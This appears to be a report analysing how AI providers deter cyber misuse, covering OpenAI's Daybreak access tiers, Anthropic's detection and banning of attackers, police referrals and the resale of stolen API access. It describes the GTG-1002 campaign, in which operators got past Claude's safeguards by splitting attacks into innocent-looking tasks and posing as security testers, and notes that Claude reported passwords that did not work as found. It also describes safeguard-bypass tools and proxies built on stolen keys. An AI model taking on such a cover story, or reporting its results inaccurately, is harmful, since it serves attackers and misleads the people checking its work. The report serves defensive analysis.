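| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
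| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have access at first. An organisation with Red approval can be considered for the model, but OpenAI decides separately whether to grant access.

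The gap between Blue and Red is much bigger than the gap between standard access and Blue, at least for the most dangerous requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for things like bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with standard access and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still declines. An individual who fools the Blue check therefore gains little of this kind of help, although the React example suggests that he can get working exploits for flaws that are already public.

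### The conditions and what they do

Persona, an identity-verification company, checks individual applicants' government IDs. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Since 1 September 2026, individuals have also needed a hardware passkey, a login credential stored on a small physical key. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, existing members had until 1 October to get one. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy off the device.

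For organisations that use the API, an account owner must turn Daybreak on for a named project, and only keys from that project work. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must also come from network addresses on an approved list. Reduced refusals stay off by default even after approval, so in the newer models the user has to switch them on for a request. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for outsiders.

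The table assigns each condition to its main technique and to a term of the expected-gain formula.

| Condition | Technique | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Reduce anonymity | Penalty, and the chance of being caught |
| Hardware passkey | Control access to facilities | Effort of taking over someone's account |
| Named API projects | Control access to facilities | Effort for thieves and unapproved colleagues |
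| Listed network addresses | Deny benefits | Chance of success with a stolen key |
| Off by default | Control access to facilities | Effort, slightly |
| Ban on resale | Set rules | None directly; it removes an excuse |

The ID check gives a customer more to lose each time OpenAI notices misuse, roughly as the $5,000 penalty did for the invented fraudster. He can't just open another account under another email address, and the police would have a name to start from. Knowing his name doesn't make OpenAI any better at noticing misuse, so the check only works if somebody is watching the account. OpenAI therefore limits arrangements under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include such an arrangement.

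The passkey protects an approved customer's account from other people, who might otherwise trick him into typing his password on a fake page. It doesn't affect what the customer himself decides to do. The address list protects organisations in a similar way, because a thief who copies an API key can't use it from his own computer.

Anyone with permission can switch on reduced refusals in a second, so the step takes almost no effort. The default matters more because an administrator has to decide which staff and projects get the switch, which limits the number of people who could misuse it. The switch may also have some effect on conscience. A person who has just turned on a setting for authorised security work can't easily tell himself that he did it by accident, and the reminder comes as he decides what to do, which is when Clarke and Homel wanted it.

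The resale ban is harder to enforce than the other conditions. A customer who relays strangers' requests through his own server sends them from a listed address, with a valid key, in an approved project. OpenAI also makes an official exception for partners that build its cyber models into their products and services, of which there are more than 35. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) presents these as a way to reach defenders through tools they already use. Partners who serve outsiders become place managers and have to check their own customers.

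### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then unreleased. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra its first model at that level.

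A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many important, well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers. In trials led by security experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator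 rights. These trials are better evidence for the rating than ExploitBench, because the definition is about unknown flaws in defended systems and ExploitBench starts from known ones.

The published benchmark results show what Astra can do with Blue access, not what it can do in the version for ordinary customers, which OpenAI released on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, general users could have it review code for security problems, but the safeguards blocked requests to create exploits. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and said that Blue users would get them later. Its troubleshooting page still describes reduced refusals on Astra for Blue users as work in progress.

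OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model is also more permissive with verified users.

The Next Web criticised the framework in August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after its warning about Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High, so the release was within the rules. But the rules governed how capable a model could be, and the change that week was in who could use it. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and restricted it more tightly than any earlier model in the programme. The Critical rating meant that the model needed strong safeguards, but OpenAI still decided which customers could use it.

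### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

An unknown flaw is valuable to an attacker only until somebody fixes it. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can find and fix some of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. In the formula, this lowers an attack's chance of success.

In an invented example, an attacker expects to spend $20,000 finding a flaw and has a 20 percent chance of making $200,000 from it. Leaving aside the risk of capture, the expected profit is $20,000. If there is a 60 percent chance that defenders will fix the flaw first, the attacker's chance of success drops to 8 percent and the expected result is a $4,000 loss. Fixing the flaw has a wider reach than an identity check because it changes the software itself, so it also works against attackers who use another company's model or none.

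Helping defenders also lets a provider reduce the rewards of misuse indirectly, since its direct power over them is limited. The closest technique is "remove targets", though here the software's owner removes them.

OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits when the pilot began in February. In September it added $1 billion, to be used over six months, for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash.

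GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that Mozilla soon began to fix them. Patch the Planet, OpenAI's joint project with the security firm Trail of Bits, covers 65 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues identified in those projects, 661 patches written and 458 patches accepted by the projects' maintainers.

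A fix had reached the official version for about a quarter of the 1,885 issues. The true share of flaws fixed may be higher, since some of those issues had not yet been confirmed as flaws. But a bank or a water utility is protected only once it installs the update, and a published fix shows attackers where the old version is weak. Their opportunities then depend on how many organisations are slow to update.

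When it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued in the model's safety documentation that broad access favoured defenders, because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that this advantage might shrink as models got better at attacking. That seems to be happening. According to Bot Mutiny's account of OpenAI's tests on a set of Linux flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 working exploits and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948. A head start is worth more to defenders when exploits are this easy to make, but they also have to use it to get fixes installed much sooner.

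### When the government chose the users

In April OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and automated checks, so that anyone who qualified could get access. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations. In the same month Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government directive barring foreign nationals.

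These access controls differ in how they select users. Daybreak applicants must show who they are and what work they do, and in principle any number of them can pass. A list of 20 organisations excludes nearly all defenders as well as nearly all attackers. A nationality rule excludes people for a trait that they can't change and that reveals little about their intentions.

There is a reasonable case for letting a government decide who gets access. It may know from intelligence work that a respectable-looking company is a front for foreign hackers, which no ID check would reveal. It can also restrict several providers at once, so an attacker turned away by one can't go to the next. Limiting access to a small list of organisations for a short period before a release gives the government time to examine the model and those organisations time to fix their most important systems.

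The case for the restriction gets weaker the longer it lasts. Much of the software that American hospitals and banks depend on has maintainers abroad, and shutting them out leaves flaws unpatched in the United States as well. A nationality rule also has no effect on domestic criminals, and it relies on predicting what sort of person will offend, which the "unidentified offender" of situational prevention was meant to make unnecessary. The limit on GPT-5.6 was short-lived, and by August OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol in production with its standard safeguards.

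### Borrowed identities and vetted insiders

OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards.

A forged or stolen ID has to get past Persona, and a stolen password is useless without the physical key. Paying someone to apply is probably easier. A criminal could give a student $500 to pass the check with his own ID, then hand over the key or sit at the computer and type what he is told. If OpenAI notices the misuse, the criminal loses $500 and an account, but the name on file is the student's, so the check has raised the penalty for the student instead of the criminal. The check still increases the effort of misuse somewhat, because it makes each new account slower and more expensive to get.

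This trick would give a criminal only Blue access. To get Red access, they would need a company that could plausibly describe its security work and pass a review, or a helper inside a company that already has approval.

The helper is the more serious problem, because the strictest personal checks apply to individuals on Blue, while OpenAI may verify an enterprise through an organisation-level process without checking each employee's ID. Under the May rules, an organisation could also attest that its own login system resisted phishing, whereas individuals had to turn on OpenAI's account protection. For its most powerful models, OpenAI therefore depends on employers to know their staff. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because an employer can act as a handler, and an employee with a career in security has far more to lose than an anonymous customer. Named projects and staff permissions also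 limit how many employees an attacker could try to recruit.

But an insider's misuse can look just like his job. Red customers may write exploits and attack live systems if they own the systems or have the owner's permission. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An ID check confirms only who the user is. When an employee tests a hospital's network under contract, the API receives the network's address and the employee's claim that the work is authorised, but not the contract.

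Restricted access has already failed at Anthropic. The Verge Today reported in May that at least a few unauthorised parties had gained access to Mythos, a security model that the company had shared only privately. OpenAI has also had a technical fault in its verification process. After correcting it, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access, apologised, and told them to apply again. It didn't explain in its notice whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks.

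By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. OpenAI's announcement of that total includes no figures for rejected applications or misuse by approved users, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme admits the right people or nearly everyone who applies.

### Researchers who are shut out

Honest researchers can still be denied access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and the FIDO Alliance noted in its account of the passkey rule that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions. Individuals need a paid plan and a compatible key. Those who work alone generally can't get Red access, however good their record. If verification fails, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

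People without access to Daybreak work under the standard safeguards, which block some legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from advanced models across the industry. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended and could interrupt work with no obvious link to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a flagged action and continue. Through the API, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the task stops, which could waste hours of an agent's work.

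Even after approval, Red users may still meet refusals, and a member whose account falls below the security requirements can lose access and have to reapply with no guarantee of success. The February pilot was meant to spare good-faith researchers this sort of trouble, and it largely has for those who pass. For example, the security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort.

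When an identity check turns away a good researcher, the flaws they would have reported stay open, which raises an attacker's chance of success. Identity checks and early access for defenders can therefore work against each other. A stricter check keeps more offenders away from OpenAI's models, but it also leaves more flaws for them to exploit by other means. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Attackers and researchers who fail the check can switch to one of those, though it may be weaker.

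## How Anthropic detects and bans attackers

Identity checks only work if somebody monitors the account, and much of the second group of techniques, increasing the risks, involves monitoring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that automated systems check its traffic for signs of misuse, a Threat Intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts, and the company bans accounts that break its usage policy.

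### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. The catalogue's 14 tactics range from scouting a target to doing the final damage, much like the steps in a crime script. The study leaves out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match.

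| What the user got Claude to help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any method | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code from security software | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, while 560 used Claude to develop malware. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and they may have carried out the later stages themselves or never reached them.

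Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Cases of building malware and similar tools fell by 12 percent. Cases of listing the user accounts on a system, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9 percent.

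Skill was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. Lateral movement was the best single marker of risk. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect the activities associated with high scores.

According to the study, better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. In principle it could explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic banned 400 of the low-risk attackers and 200 of the higher-risk ones. In the second half, with better detectors, it banned 400 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers. The higher-risk share of bans would rise from 33 to 56 percent even though the attackers hadn't changed. The move from preparation to work inside networks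 suggests that something did change, but that evidence comes from the same banned accounts.

A list of bans also can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed. It leaves out anyone who avoided Claude for fear of getting caught, so it can't show whether monitoring deters people. The need for detailed evidence probably makes busy accounts more likely to be included than a user who asked two careful questions and left. The study counts accounts, so someone who came back after a ban may appear twice.

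### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

The attacker with the maximum score of 100 ran a campaign that Anthropic had already made public. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, but doesn't explain how the company identified the group. MITRE's entry is slightly more cautious, describing a "likely China nexus" actor. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

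The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source security-testing tools. A person chose each target. The group's own software then split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and handed them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself and did not reveal the purpose of the whole attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

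Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People still decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

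The cover story worked on Claude for a while. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity set off its detection systems. At the campaign's peak, Claude was handling thousands of requests, several per second, too fast for any human team to have typed them.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, so parts of the campaign may have kept running for some of that time. It also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and gave information to the authorities. Afterwards the company improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

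### Less effort and little to fear

The campaign affects two terms of the expected-gain formula, including effort. In a hypothetical example, a hacker values his time at $50 an hour and needs 40 hours to attack a target that offers a 5 percent chance of $20,000. Leaving aside the risk of capture, he would spend $2,000 worth of time for an expected return of $1,000, so he doesn't attack. If a model does 85 percent of the work for $200 in fees, his total cost falls to $500 and the same target becomes worth attacking. Many organisations have presumably been safe because attacking them would have taken more of a skilled person's time than it was worth.

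Attackers can also use a model to do the extra work that a defence creates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer flagged it. In the past, the group's programmers would have had to spend time responding to each new detection.

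The same report, from September 2026, found that the method used in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals. Its cases show that people without government backing can run such attacks. Because the report covers only the most notable cases, it doesn't show how common the attacks are.

A provider can still increase the effort needed to misuse its own API. GTG-1002 needed a cover story and software that hid its purpose. Preparing them took some work, but the group could reuse both against every target.

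The penalty is also a weak deterrent for some attackers. An ordinary fraudster may fear losing his account because a new one costs money, and he may fear the police more. A state-backed operator's employer pays for his accounts, and the government that would have to arrest him is the one that gave him the work, so a ban does him little harm. Cornish and Clarke assumed that even their predatory offender, who has no scruples, cares about getting caught.

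Exposure can hurt such groups because victims who know about an intrusion can change passwords and close off the attacker's access, and other defenders can learn the group's methods. But exposure mostly makes the current operation less rewarding. The ten-day investigation was useful chiefly because it interrupted the campaign, and nothing suggests that it frightened the group.

### How certain is a ban?

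The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on punishment in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the sentence. Studies consistently found a deterrent effect when police forces grew or concentrated their officers in high-crime places. Lengthening already long prison sentences had a modest effect at best. Nagin's conclusion about certainty covers only the chance of getting caught, because there is much less good evidence about what follows, such as the chance of conviction.

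Nagin also distinguished between police who act as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages crime before anyone attempts it, and police who catch offenders afterwards. He cited Denmark, where the German occupiers arrested the whole police force in September 1944. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, was much less affected.

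A classifier that blocks API requests as they arrive is the closest thing to a sentinel, though an attacker may not know it is there until he tries something. Investigators who ban an account days later are more like detectives. Misuse of a model is closer to fraud than to street robbery, so the strongest evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime comes from crimes that don't much resemble model misuse.

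A bigger difference is that a ban removes only the account, so the attacker, unlike someone under arrest, can open another. Suppose a provider bans every attacker but takes ten days to find each one, and a replacement account costs $100. The attacker is certain to be caught, but he pays $3,650 a year for new accounts, which he can treat as a running cost. If the provider found each replacement within a day, he would pay $36,500 and have to start again every day.

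However, attackers may find it easy to start again after a ban, because a ban doesn't delete the files on their computers. GTG-1002's software kept track of each attack, and Claude wrote notes on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the attack's progress. Anthropic says these notes helped the operators resume after interruptions.

To achieve certainty in Nagin's sense, a provider must therefore recognise the person behind a new account, whether from payment details, devices, behaviour or verified identity. Companies must also cooperate to some extent, since a user banned by Anthropic can sign up with OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only what happens on Claude. It shares technical traces, attackers' methods and the results of investigations with partners in government and industry. It also contributed findings from the 832 accounts to Verizon's annual report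 on data breaches.

A shared list of malware files quickly goes out of date when a group's agents rebuild the files automatically. A description of how the group works should last longer, but ATT&CK has no entries yet for some of what makes these attackers dangerous, such as an agent that chooses its own next step inside a network. Without common terms, two companies could investigate the same group and not realise it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE.

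### When providers tell the police

Besides banning an account, a provider can report its user to the police, who can act against the person. Reports of child sexual abuse material commonly go through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews them and sends them on to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the centre in the first half of 2026.

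Threats of violence involve more discretion. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu about what may be the first arrest prompted by an AI report to police, notes that American law allows a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency but doesn't set specific safety standards. The company has to decide which conversations are serious enough to disclose.

OpenAI made that decision in June 2025, when it banned a user's ChatGPT account without telling the police. The user later carried out one of Canada's worst mass shootings. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, then killed herself.

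O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and staff reviewed whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, despite its system for recognising banned users who return.

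By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria and no longer expected a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider the danger imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Work on those criteria had begun several months earlier, so the company apparently didn't review old bans when it changed them. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at finding repeat offenders, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

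In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* gave the test for police referrals as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that there was no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027. It is also restricting what ChatGPT will tell anyone about past mass attacks, which is a fairly direct use of the technique "discourage imitation".

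Much of the Tumbler Ridge record is still not public, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the reviewers in June 2025 missed something obvious. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported the attorney general's complaint that the company would not hand over the conversations. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

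A referral in Florida went differently. In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with a gun in the car park of her gym. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest. Huxiu reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His messages specified the target, means and timing, so the case would probably have met even the stricter test.

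Referral can work without deterring anyone. A person who expects to die in an attack has no penalty to fear, but a police officer or relative who learns of the plan may be able to stop it. In terms of routine activity theory, the provider passes what it knows to someone who can act as a handler or guardian.

Dangerous users are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless people. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 are planning an attack. A classifier that flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 harmless users. People have to sort through the flagged users, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that couldn't keep up. A looser threshold for referring cases to the police would catch more planners, but it would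 also send police to the homes of more people who were writing a novel or venting.

Anthropic makes such referrals too. Brinsa, in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), counted two within six weeks and criticised the company for not publishing a threshold for either. A rule can hardly deter users who don't know about it, and they can't use it to judge what they can safely discuss.

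### Looking for patterns in private data

The objection to this monitoring is that people tell models things they would not want a company to read. Huxiu adds that fear of being reported may make users censor themselves, so someone with violent thoughts may hide them from the model and get no help. Psychotherapists in the United States have faced the same conflict between confidentiality and the duty to warn since the Tarasoff case in the 1970s. Nobody knows how many users stay silent for this reason, and providers can't find out from their own data.

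Businesses such as law firms, banks and drug companies object because they have legal duties to control who sees their information. Many had arranged for "zero data retention", under which a provider discards requests and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic had always kept consumers' conversations, but from 9 June 2026 it required even customers with zero data retention to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used its new model Fable 5.

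Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the rule is needed because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each request and immediately deletes it will not connect them. GTG-1002 had split up its work this way. But many regulated companies said they couldn't use a model under the rule, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the September announcement as a retreat after their pushback.

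Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the replacement, entered public beta in November. The customer stores its requests and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated system reads a rolling window of this data and looks for patterns across requests, such as attempts to build cyberweapons or signs that someone has stolen a password. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the case contains no prompts or responses, that no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't train on them. On Amazon's and Google's own AI platforms, the cloud company runs the whole system.

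The software firm MindStudio argues that "zero data retention" is the wrong name for this, since Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the data. The criticism is fair, but software does the reading, and the customer controls the storage and can log every access. Because the data is stored with the customer, a thief who broke into Anthropic also wouldn't find a month of a bank's conversations there.

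The arrangement works best when the offender is a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password. The employer can identify and dismiss a rogue employee, which is a heavier penalty than a ban. It works badly if the customer itself is the offender, because the alert then goes to the suspect. Anthropic reduces that danger by limiting the system to eligible organisations and still screening individual requests. But in an inquiry like the one in September 2025, its investigators could not read through such a customer's conversations without the customer's help.

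## Stolen access and copied models

Someone who steals an API key can use it or sell access to others. Selling access makes money only while buyers can find the seller and the key still works, so a provider can use the third group of techniques, reducing the rewards. A provider can also use these techniques against distillation, because the copier wants the model's own answers.

### The Storm-2139 network

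In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over the resale of access to AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and sorts its members into three roles. Creators wrote tools to bypass the services' safeguards. Providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. Users made images that broke Microsoft's rules, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. CyberScoop put the number of such images in the thousands.

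The network used login credentials that legitimate customers had accidentally left exposed in public places. Its software included a reverse proxy, a server that forwards requests to another server. A buyer sent a request to the proxy, which attached a stolen key and passed the request to the provider. The buyer never held the key, and the request appeared to come from the key's owner. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleged that one defendant also had a version of the proxy built for Google's cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. With these, he could have kept selling access even if Microsoft had cancelled every stolen key to its own service.

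The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the operation depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members began guessing which of them Microsoft had sued. Some people posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, including suspected members, emailed the lawyers to blame someone else. One of these emails described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

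In February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer members of the group to US and foreign police.

Seizing the website clearly fits "disrupt markets", since it separated sellers from buyers. Cancelling a stolen key fits "deny benefits", but only until the thief finds another exposed key. "Identify property" fits less well. A key identifies its owner, as a serial number identifies a bicycle, but a serial number helps mainly because a buyer or a police officer can read it. When a key is used behind a proxy, only the provider sees it, and the provider has to notice that the owner's traffic has changed. According to one email to the lawyers, the sellers falsely told their users that the keys were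 donations.

Naming the defendants is a form of "reduce anonymity", one of the techniques that increase the risk to offenders. The criminal referrals are punishment, which the 25 techniques leave out. Microsoft took the members' quarrelling as a sign of a powerful deterrent effect. The quarrelling does show that members felt exposed, and people who suspect each other of talking to lawyers will find it harder to run a business together. But the size of the market depends more on the buyers, and Microsoft gave no figures for how many of them stopped and how many found another seller.

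### How long takedowns last

Researchers have measured this for a similar trade, the sale of "booter" services. A booter is a website that, for about $10 to $20 a month, will flood a chosen internet address with traffic until its connection fails. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like Storm-2139, booters let people with little skill rent a capability they couldn't build.

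Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks using decoy computers that booters tried to use in their floods, and checked the counts against the totals that booters advertised. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal variation, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. They found five, each coinciding with an event that people in the booter trade would have noticed.

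| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A further sentence for one author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
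| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues found the falls first and matched events to them afterwards, so some matches could be coincidence, and they were cautious about cause and effect. They saw no consistent effect from court cases. The Mirai result looks large, but other events were disturbing the market at the time. Removing one booter, even the biggest, had little lasting effect. The two longest falls followed actions that made booters in general hard to find. The forum closure needed no arrests; the website's owner shut the section after a phone call from an FBI agent.

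A fall of 32 percent for ten weeks prevents about 6 percent of a year's attacks. Repeating the operation might prevent more, and police tried this from late 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of seizures by American, British and Dutch police. The first, in December 2022, hit 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. The second, in May 2023, hit 11, and all of them came back, typically in under two days. Operators had become quicker at getting a new web address running. According to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), one operator had registered a replacement address six months before the 2018 seizures, and it was among the world's million most popular sites three days after the FBI took the old one.

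The revived sites received 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the seized sites had, and 23 of the 48 booters from the first wave never reopened. Yet the number of attacks fell by only 20 to 40 percent after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. Christmas may partly explain even the first fall, since attacks often drop then anyway. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the customers or that users changed their methods. The seizures ruined particular sellers without reducing demand, a case of displacement to other sellers.

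AI providers have an advantage over police who seize booter websites. Booters often bounce their traffic off badly configured machines across the internet, and nobody can switch all of those off. Stolen AI access works only if the provider's own computers process the requests. If Microsoft can recognise a proxy's traffic, it can cancel each new key soon after the seller starts using it, even if the seller has moved to a new web address. The booter results are therefore a fair guide to the effect of seizing a website, but they probably understate the effect of combining seizure with quick cancellation.

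Payment is another weak point. Collier and colleagues cite a study of the booter service vDOS, which found that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably stayed profitable, but it lost many casual customers who found a new payment method too much trouble.

### Police adverts

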